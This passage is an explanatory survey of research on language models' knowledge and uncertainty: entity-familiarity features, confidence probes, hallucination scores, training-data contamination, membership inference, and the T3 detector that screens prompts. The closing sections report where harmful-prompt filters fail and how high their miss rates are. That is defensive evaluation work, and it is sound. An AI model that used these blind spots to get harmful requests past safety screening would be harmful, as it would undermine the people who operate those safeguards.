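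In the third case, the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

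In a made-up example of how the mistake arises, the "can't answer" features start at 10, and the model declines if they stay above 5. Jordan's name lowers them to 1, and the model answers correctly. Batkin's name leaves them at 10, so the model declines. Karpathy's name lowers them to 4, so the model answers even though it has no suitable paper to name. The reduction here depends only on the name, so it would be the same for a question the model could answer.

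The circuit was only a partial explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the changes that did alter its answers were large compared with the features' normal activity.

### Steering and ordinary use

Ferrando and colleagues' changes were also large, with $\alpha d_j$ about twice as long as the embedding it was added to. A change that large might affect parts of the model that the feature doesn't normally influence. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) therefore tested the same Gemma features using only values that the features take on real questions.

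They paired a question about an unknown entity with a similar question about a known one. Then they copied the feature's value from the first into the second and measured how much of the normal difference in declining this reproduced. If $Y(\text{known}, z)$ is the rate of declining on known-entity questions when the feature has value $z$, the fraction is

$$\rho = \frac{Y(\text{known}, z_{\text{unknown}}) - Y(\text{known}, z_{\text{known}})}{Y(\text{unknown}, z_{\text{unknown}}) - Y(\text{known}, z_{\text{known}})}$$

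If a model declines 60% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of questions about known ones, the normal difference is 50 percentage points. If copying the value raises the rate for known entities from 10% to 12%, $\rho$ is 2/50, or 0.04.

Che and Li confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that strong steering makes the model decline. But copying natural values of either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference. In another test, they asked about an entity by a rare alias, which lowered accuracy. Giving the known-name feature the value it has for the common name did not restore accuracy. The method can detect such effects, since a separate direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at natural values.

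These results weaken the claim that these two features control whether Gemma declines, but the model may still use familiarity in another form. Che and Li also tested a direction calculated from the difference between the average embeddings of known and unknown entities. In Llama, copying its value from unknown to known entities strongly affected whether the model declined, while copying it from known to unknown entities had a weak effect. In Gemma the pattern was reversed. One possible reason is that several parts of a model carry the same information, so when one is changed, the others still produce the usual behaviour.

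Other follow-ups also had mixed results. Che and Li cite a replication on Qwen, a family of Alibaba models, in which steering a single feature did not make confidence more accurate, and removing several features increased hallucination. They also cite evidence that the direction for detecting invented entities can differ from the one that makes a model decline to answer. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extended the work beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked on this wrong fact.

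### Knowing a name without knowing the answer

Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known only if the model could recall at least two facts about it, so their labels don't fully separate recognising a name from knowing facts about it. They also discarded entities that fell between known and unknown, which probably included many familiar names about which the model could recall little.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy separately in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked the models to identify athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of these categories had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

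Brzezinka used two measures of how concentrated the model's internal activity was before it produced any answer. One, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 1/1,000 if a thousand neurons share it equally. The better measure for each model and group distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. It distinguished famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the measures were detecting more than the odd look of invented names. The smallest model did about as well as the largest.

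Accuracy depended much more on size. Brzezinka had each model answer five times about each famous athlete, and another AI model judged the answers:

| Model size | All five answers correct, strict judge | All five answers correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

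The strict judge made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit, so the lenient figures are probably a better measure of the models' factual knowledge. Even so, the smallest model detected famous athletes almost perfectly but usually got something important wrong about them. It often identified the person correctly and then invented achievements. This fits the idea that a model needs more training text about someone to learn reliable facts than to recognise the name.

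The models also rarely acted on the signal. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for one sentence, which may have encouraged a direct answer but still allowed "I don't know". Brzezinka's single-author preprint covers one family of models, so other models may behave differently.

Detecting wrong answers about familiar names was harder. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, did best, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the largest model. Brzezinka considers this suggestive rather than established, because the results varied widely between models and between definitions of a correct answer. A method that compares the meanings of several answers to the same question reached up to 0.87. This method did worse than the activity measures at detecting invented names, perhaps because a model can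 give consistent answers about a person who doesn't exist.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts mistakes directly. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found one that was more active before wrong answers than correct ones (AUROC 0.732). In ordinary text, it responds to undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

### What a model reports about its own knowledge

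The simplest test of whether a model knows something is to ask it. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew each entity, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Newer models make this mistake less often. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names. They also matched slightly misspelled names to the intended public figures, whereas "Michael Joordan" activated Gemma's unknown-name feature. Users who mistype a name would probably prefer the newer models' behaviour.

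Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage is not much more reliable. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that states 95% confidence in every answer and gets 30% right has an error of 0.65. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a Qwen model's stated confidence had an error of 0.661 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A probe trained on a different set of trivia questions was better calibrated than the stated confidence and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe could still rank answers to mathematics problems, but its percentages were no longer accurate.

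*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, on factual recall and logical reasoning, probes had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence and nearly half the calibration error. Probes generally did better on activity recorded after the model had worked out its answer than before. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model that predicts future events also had an internal signal that was better calibrated than its stated probabilities. The paper concludes that overconfidence is due more to how models report their confidence than to a lack of self-knowledge.

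One reason may be that a model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), one probe predicted how accurate Qwen-2.5-7B would be, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but most benchmarks use a single wording.

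However, a probe that beats the model's own report may still be a poor detector. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes stated confidence as uninformative in seven leading models, but gives AUROCs of only 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on the same questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), internal activity only weakly distinguished correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.59), although the model acted on its internal confidence when it chose whether to answer.

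These probes also measure something different from Ferrando and colleagues' features. Researchers train the probes on correct and incorrect answers, so they predict correctness. In the last of these studies, the model's internal activity at the end of the question barely predicted its later confidence, which emerged only once the model had processed the answer options. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, could already measure familiarity at the name itself.

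### Scoring each token as a classifier's choice

A language model chooses each token much as an image classifier chooses a label, by using the final embedding to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts two out-of-distribution scores from image classification to detect wrong answers in reasoning problems.

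The first, NCI, measures how closely the embedding $z$ lines up with the weight vector $w$ of the highest-scoring token, after subtracting the average embedding in the training data. Nobody can easily calculate that average for a language model, because the training data is huge and often secret. Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. In the Llama model they studied most closely, this point is zero, and the score reduces to

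$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{w^\top z}{\|z\|}$$

This is the maximum logit divided by the length of the embedding, which closely resembles Müller and Hein's correction to the Mahalanobis distance.

The second score, fDBD, estimates how far the embedding would have to move before another token $c$ overtook the leader. With the same simplification, it is

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{top}} - \ell_c}{\|w_{\text{top}} - w_c\|\,\|z\|}$$

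averaged over the alternative tokens. Suppose the top logit is 8, an alternative has 6, their weight vectors are 2 apart and the embedding has length 10. The result is 2/(2 × 10) = 0.1. If the alternative's logit were 7.8, it would be 0.01, a much less certain choice. The detector averages these scores over all the tokens in an answer and flags the answer if the average is low.

The tests used commonsense questions (CSQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice algebra (AQuA). Every wrong answer counted as a hallucination, including arithmetic slips. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer, P(True) has the model judge whether its answer is correct, and SelfCheckGPT checks several answers for contradictions between them.

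| Score | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |

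Asking the model worked fairly well for Qwen, but for Llama it was no better than guessing, and on algebra it was worse than guessing. The two OOD scores did better than asking in every column. They also need only one answer and no extra training, and they added less than a millisecond to the usual time of about 32 milliseconds per token.

Restricting fDBD to the 1,000 most likely alternatives raised Llama's AUROC on commonsense questions from 0.682 to 0.692. Distances to irrelevant tokens are always large and carry little information, like the irrelevant features in Li and colleagues' oracle test. On a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, fDBD still beat perplexity on all three sets of questions, but NCI scored slightly below perplexity on school mathematics, with 0.758 against 0.769.

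Both scores measure how clearly one token beats the alternatives, so, like other scores based on logits, they can miss confident errors. If a model confidently names the wrong paper for a familiar researcher, each token in the title may win by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues report that their methods' advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions whose answers are often only a few tokens long. A short answer, such as a name or a year, gives the detector far fewer uncertain steps to average than a long chain of reasoning does.

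## Counting what a language model read in training

A language model's known-name features and logits give only indirect evidence of what its training text contained. If the developer has published that text, anyone can search it and count occurrences. This gives an actual count, unlike a game-playing agent's pseudo-count, but the person counting still has to decide what to count and how to interpret the number.

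Size is the first obstacle. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, calculated that a table of every five-token phrase in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and longer phrases would need far more. They sorted the text instead. Their index, a suffix array, takes every position in the text, looks at everything from there to the end, and puts these endings in alphabetical order. For the text "to be or not to be", the order is:

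1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All endings that start with the same phrase are next to each other in the list. The last two start with "to be", so the phrase's count is 2. A program finds the first and last endings in such a block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 41 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. The index takes up seven bytes per token, and counting a phrase of any length takes under 20 milliseconds on average.

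### One phrase and its matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of index to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The tool finds the longest pieces of an answer that occur word for word in the training text, then keeps those with the lowest product of token frequencies. A piece with three tokens that each make up 1 in 100,000 of the training text has a product of $10^{-15}$, so it ranks ahead of a piece with five tokens that each make up 1 in 100, which has a product of $10^{-10}$. For each piece it keeps, the tool retrieves up to ten training passages and ranks them by how well their words match the whole conversation. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens took 4.46 seconds for an average answer.

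In one example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found ten training documents with exactly those words. The tool retrieves at most ten, so the true count could be much higher. The full count would show how common the wording was, but not whether the claim is true, because websites copy each other's mistakes. It also wouldn't show that these documents caused the answer, because OLMo might have written the same sentence without them after learning the fact from pages that worded it differently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes or as supporting evidence.

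A count of zero is just as easy to misread. The sentence "Seattle put up its Space Needle in time for the 1962 fair" may appear nowhere in the training text, even though the text often states the same fact in other words.

To score a whole statement, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) averages the counts $c(g_i)$ of its six-token phrases and takes the logarithm:

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(g_i)\right)$$

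If a statement has three such phrases, with counts of 0, 3 and 297, the average count is 100, and nearly all of it comes from one phrase. A new claim that includes a stock expression can therefore look familiar. The individual counts can also be slightly off. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) calls its frequencies approximate because the public index mostly splits text into tokens differently from the models under study.

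### Relevant documents and correct answers

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted training documents by subject instead of wording. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

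The counts were rough. When the researchers checked 300 of these documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Simpler counts, of documents that mentioned only one of the two names, were worse and did not predict accuracy when the names rarely appeared together.

This correlation might arise because questions about obscure subjects are harder, but people who had the necessary background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on a large web collection and another on the same collection without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

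The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so part of its drop in performance was probably due to less training overall. A third model, trained with a random 30% of the text removed, would have shown how large that part was.

Interventions can be more precise in small models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) describes retraining a small GPT-2 model after removing a single sequence from its training text. Across 50 sequences, the effect of removal correlated at 0.71 with a score that needs no retraining. Retraining a large model for every question would take far too much compute, so most studies of large models use correlations or estimates of what removal would do.

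### Facts, translation and arithmetic

Frequency matters more for some tasks than for others. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared four tasks using Pythia, a family of open models. They paired phrases in questions with related phrases in answers, then estimated from the training text

$$P(\text{answer phrase} \mid \text{question phrase}) = \frac{\text{number of documents with both}}{\text{number of documents with the question phrase}}$$

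If 200 documents contain the question phrase and 50 of these also contain the answer phrase, the estimate is 0.25. Pythia's own probabilities rose and fell with these estimates on TriviaQA's factual questions, with a rank correlation above 0.35 for short phrases. The relationship was weaker on exam questions, especially those that required reasoning, and was not significant for translation or school mathematics.

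On all four tasks, sufficiently large models did better where the training text contained more relevant phrase pairs. Relevant text seems to help with translation too, even though the model's word choices don't match the frequencies in the text. The mathematics result is weak evidence of generalisation, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

Wang and colleagues also had another model rewrite the instructions so that their phrases were more or less common in the training text. A Pythia model answered 17% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with the more familiar instructions and 9% with the less familiar ones. On mathematics, the figures were 2.6% and 2.8%. Each figure comes from only one wording of the instructions, so something other than frequency may explain the difference.

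Researchers can instead make the problems less familiar. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) replaces whole numbers with decimals or restates arithmetic in base 2. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be that the rewritten problems are rarer in the training data, but they may also be harder.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how individual documents affected a model's answers. If $f$ is the log probability of an answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$ its loss on training document $x$, the document's influence is

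$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

Each $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights most quickly increases the quantity that follows it, and $H$ describes how the loss curves. A positive influence means counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more likely. To check the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

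"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored 5 million training documents by their influence on how models with 7 and 35 billion parameters answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they almost never contained the answer, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many reasoning questions of the same type, and often demonstrated the method in formulas or code.

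For simple mathematics, the number of worked examples of a method in the training data may be a better predictor of whether a model can solve a problem than the number of times that exact problem appeared. This may not apply to harder reasoning, since the researchers used only types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time.

### Matching wording and matching meaning

Developers usually look for shared phrases when they remove test questions from training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a set of open models, describes a search for any eight consecutive tokens from a benchmark. The models' developers acknowledge that this search misses paraphrased and translated questions.

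Small changes are enough to break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source is ranked.

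In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of OLMo 3's post-training data and 1% of its earlier training data for examples that match test questions in meaning. They call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function for the same job. The researchers found semantic duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder CodeForces problems.

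The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Together, they removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. MBPP's exercises are so basic that any large collection of code would probably include equivalents.

Spiesberger and colleagues found candidates by comparing embeddings, which has the opposite weakness, because texts on the same topic often have similar embeddings even if one is no help in answering the other. Among the closest 0.1% of matches, almost none of those with the lowest similarity were duplicates. Duplicates made up 60% to 85% of the matches with a similarity above 0.8, so counting all of those would still include many false ones. Most of the close matches for a set of difficult logic puzzles were much easier puzzles of the same kind. The researchers therefore had a language model judge each pair. *SoftMatcha 2*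 (2026) uses a method between exact search and embedding comparison. It searches for phrases with similar words, and lists 36 contaminated benchmark questions that an exact search had missed.

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 3 on one half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half, whether the training problems were exact copies or reworded. Training on non-duplicate texts with the most similar embeddings produced almost no gain. When the researchers mixed in reworded problems at a realistic rate of 4 in 10,000 examples, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points.

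On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied questions and 2 points on the others. Reworded versions raised it by 9 points on the reworded questions and 7 points on the others.

Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that the model had learned one test's style of question rather than a broader skill. But the benchmark related to MuSR was so difficult that OLMo 3 scored close to chance on it, and a modest improvement might not have shown up. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, and gains were larger when that model was better, so the duplicates may not account for the whole effect.

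### When the training text is secret

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. This is called membership inference. The simplest test uses the probability that the model gives the text, because training on a text raises its probability. But simple or repetitive text is easy to predict even if it is new. The Zlib test adjusts for this with an ordinary file compressor:

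$$s(x) = \frac{-\log p(x)}{\text{compressed size of } x}$$

A low score suggests that the text was in the training data. Suppose a list of dates and a news article each have a negative log probability of 400 bits, but the list compresses to 500 bits and the article to 2,000. Dividing gives scores of 0.8 for the list and 0.2 for the article, so the article is more likely to have been in the training data. Serrà and colleagues' correction for simple images is similar but subtracts the compressed size instead of dividing by it.

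Early results looked better than they were. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, and a program could separate many of these texts by the events they mention, without using the language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such "blind" methods can do far better than published tests on the same benchmarks. Its solution is to save a model partway through training and compare texts the model has already trained on with texts from the same source that it would have trained on next.

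Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched the two groups by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. They also rejected "unseen" texts if at least 20% of their 13-token phrases appeared in OLMo 2's training data. After this matching, a classifier that used only word frequencies had an average AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. These are the AUROCs for three of the 18 membership tests, averaged over four sizes of OLMo 2:

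| Test | Pre-training text | Mid-training text | Post-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| MinK++, which uses the least expected tokens | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Pre-training uses most of the text, mid-training adds selected material, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions. Zlib's overall average of 0.68 tied for the highest with a test that needs labelled examples. The mid-training scores were higher mainly because that stage included curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42, so a high score on a poorly matched benchmark is weak evidence that a test works.

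Ordinary pre-training text is hard to detect because one document among billions barely changes the model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the signal from each text weakens as datasets grow and models make fewer passes through them. Some newer tests therefore combine evidence from a whole dataset. Repetition makes detection easier. According to research reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025), the more often a text appears in training, the more of it people can extract from the model.

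### A coding test that models had already seen

Public benchmarks are likely to appear repeatedly in training data because people copy and discuss them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives a problem description and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. The descriptions, the original fixes and the projects' release notes are public.

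OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an attempt to extract this material from three models. GPT-5 received each task with its original fix and had 15 turns to question each model about it. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix, including the class and method names, from a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of a task's description and fix from only its identification number. Programming skill alone would not produce such details, so they are much stronger evidence that a model saw the tasks in training than a slightly raised probability is. GPT-5 could have given away the answers, but another model checked for this and people reviewed the published examples.

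These examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 each model had seen, or how much this raised its score. OpenAI's claim that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

Flaws in the benchmark's tests and task descriptions also made exposure more valuable. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling, in its written reasoning, that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The information came from release notes, which a filter for copies of the benchmark's questions could easily miss.

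OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its check found less contamination there, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

### Games built to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to avoid the problem by using tasks invented to be new to models. Each is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. Humans can solve all of the games.

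ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in September 2026 with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game, and this one carries forward only the notes the model writes. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the same harness. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cited the 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises comparisons of the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one in TNW's own earlier coverage, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

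Astra's results are good evidence that a model can succeed at a particular task without having seen it before. They also show that a model may fail at an unfamiliar task for reasons other than unfamiliarity. The games were equally unfamiliar on both harnesses, so many of Astra's failures on the Standard harness probably came from losing track of earlier reasoning.

A game also becomes more familiar as the model plays it, so the number of moves roughly measures how much new experience the model needs. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

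It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were. Nobody outside OpenAI can search Astra's training data, so the claim that the games were new to it relies on the designers' judgement rather than a count. The scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps private, but other games are public, and Astra may have trained on those or on similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found that practice on some of a benchmark's questions can raise scores on the rest without improving related skills. The published scores can't show whether this happened with Astra.

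The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player can learn the rules by trying things and seeing what happens. In unfamiliar work outside a game, a model may get no clear sign that an attempt has failed, and the attempt may do damage. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's results make it a general intelligence.

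## Screening a language model's inputs by resemblance to ordinary use

Companies that run chatbots often check each prompt before the model answers it, usually with a classifier trained on examples of harmful prompts. The classifier may miss an attack unlike any of those examples, so its developers have to keep collecting new examples. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) instead presents T3, a detector that learns what acceptable prompts look like and flags any prompt that differs too much from them. Its developers need a good sample of what honest users ask, but they don't have to foresee what attackers will try.

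### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 starts with about 40,000 harmless prompts from public collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which contain questions and instructions for AI assistants. Three separate models turn each prompt into an embedding that reflects its meaning. T3 doesn't use the chatbot's internal activity, so it can screen prompts for any model.

For each kind of embedding, T3 draws a ball around every harmless reference prompt, just large enough to contain its $k$ nearest reference neighbours. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to contain its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other prompts in the same batch. It then computes four statistics:

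- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by $km$, where $m$ is the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

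Using three embeddings gives twelve numbers per prompt. T3 calculates these for harmless prompts and fits a simple model to them, either a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the examples. The worse a new prompt's numbers fit this model, the higher its strangeness score, and T3 flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. As in the typicality test for images, unusually high values can count against a prompt as well as unusually low ones.

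Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the batch. Suppose there are 1,000 reference prompts, the batch has 100 prompts and $k$ is 5. If the whole batch is harmless, the ball around each prompt contains about 5% of the batch and should contain about 5% of the reference prompts too, so recall is about 0.05. If half the batch consists of insults, the nearest neighbours of an insult are other insults. Its ball is small and may contain no reference prompts, in which case its recall is 0 and it stands out. But if a single insult arrives with 99 harmless prompts, its ball must extend far enough to contain five of them. Because the harmless prompts resemble the reference prompts, the ball should again contain about 5% of the reference prompts, and the insult's recall looks normal.

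Ganguly and colleagues tested a version of T3 with only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch. Its error rate on four benchmarks was 21% to 35%, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% for the full version. In a live service, where attacks are rare, the full version might perform more like the weaker one.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The paper's main error figure for T3 appears to be the share of harmful prompts it misses when its threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. The paper describes the figure as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful ones. But in a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the figure is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 and can't be a share of 250. If the figure is a miss rate, the false-alarm rate is 5% in every test, and the claimed reduction in false alarms is a reduction in misses.

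These results are for the version that uses a support vector machine. The other systems include Llama Guard and PolyGuard, which are models trained to recognise harmful content, and Perspective API, a commercial service that rates how toxic comments are.

| Source of harmful prompts | T3's AUROC | T3's miss rate | Lowest miss rate of another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social-media posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
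| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard) |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench (toxic prompts, against safe ones that sound risky) | 0.934 | 25.2% | 14.8% (Llama Guard) |

T3's lead on OffensEval is very large, but a detector could do well on that test just by recognising social-media posts, because the harmful prompts were posts and the safe ones were mostly instructions to an assistant. Adding harmless posts to the safe prompts would have shown whether T3 was doing this. The same problem affects its AUROC of over 0.99 on prompts that violate policies about computer code, because the safe prompts in that test were general ones.

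T3 also had AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that, to the detector, harmful content looks similar in every language. But they don't report how often T3 flags harmless prompts in each language, and a detector that flagged everything written in Polish would get an excellent score on toxic Polish prompts.

Results on plainly worded harmful requests were mixed. T3 did well on AdvBench, missed more than half of the harmful requests in HarmBench and was not much better than guessing on BeaverTails. On AdvBench, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, so it usually rated the harmful requests as more ordinary than the safe prompts. This casts some doubt on Ganguly and colleagues' premise that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work.

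The reference prompts also have to be safe. In another test, the "safe" examples came from a collection with a lot of profanity, and neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance.

### Choosing what counts as ordinary

The training distribution, the usual reference for image classifiers, would be a poor one for a general language model. The model's training text covers much of the web, including insults, scams and dangerous instructions, so a harmful request may closely resemble text that appeared many times in its training data. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) mention further difficulties in *AP-OOD*. Developers often keep the training data secret, and test examples that such broad data doesn't already cover are hard to find. Training also has several phases, so it isn't clear which phase's data should define what is familiar.

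Inputs can also be compared with a narrower reference, the service's intended use. If a bank collects typical requests to its customer assistant as the reference, a request for a poem about the sea would count as unfamiliar, even though the model was trained on thousands of such poems. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei (2026) sees an urgent need for ways to keep models to their intended use and considers steering them with prompts a promising first step. Another option is a separate detector for off-topic requests.

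Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built one for this purpose. It uses sparse autoencoders, the tool that Ferrando and colleagues used to find features for familiar names, on Google's Gemma 2 models. At each layer, the detector keeps the ten most active features after discarding those that respond to almost any text. From examples of in-scope text, it then counts how often feature $i$ in one layer appears with feature $j$ in the next. If $C(i,j)$ is this count, $N(i)$ is the total for feature $i$ and $D$ is the number of features, the estimated probability of the transition is

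$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + \alpha}{N(i) + \alpha D}$$

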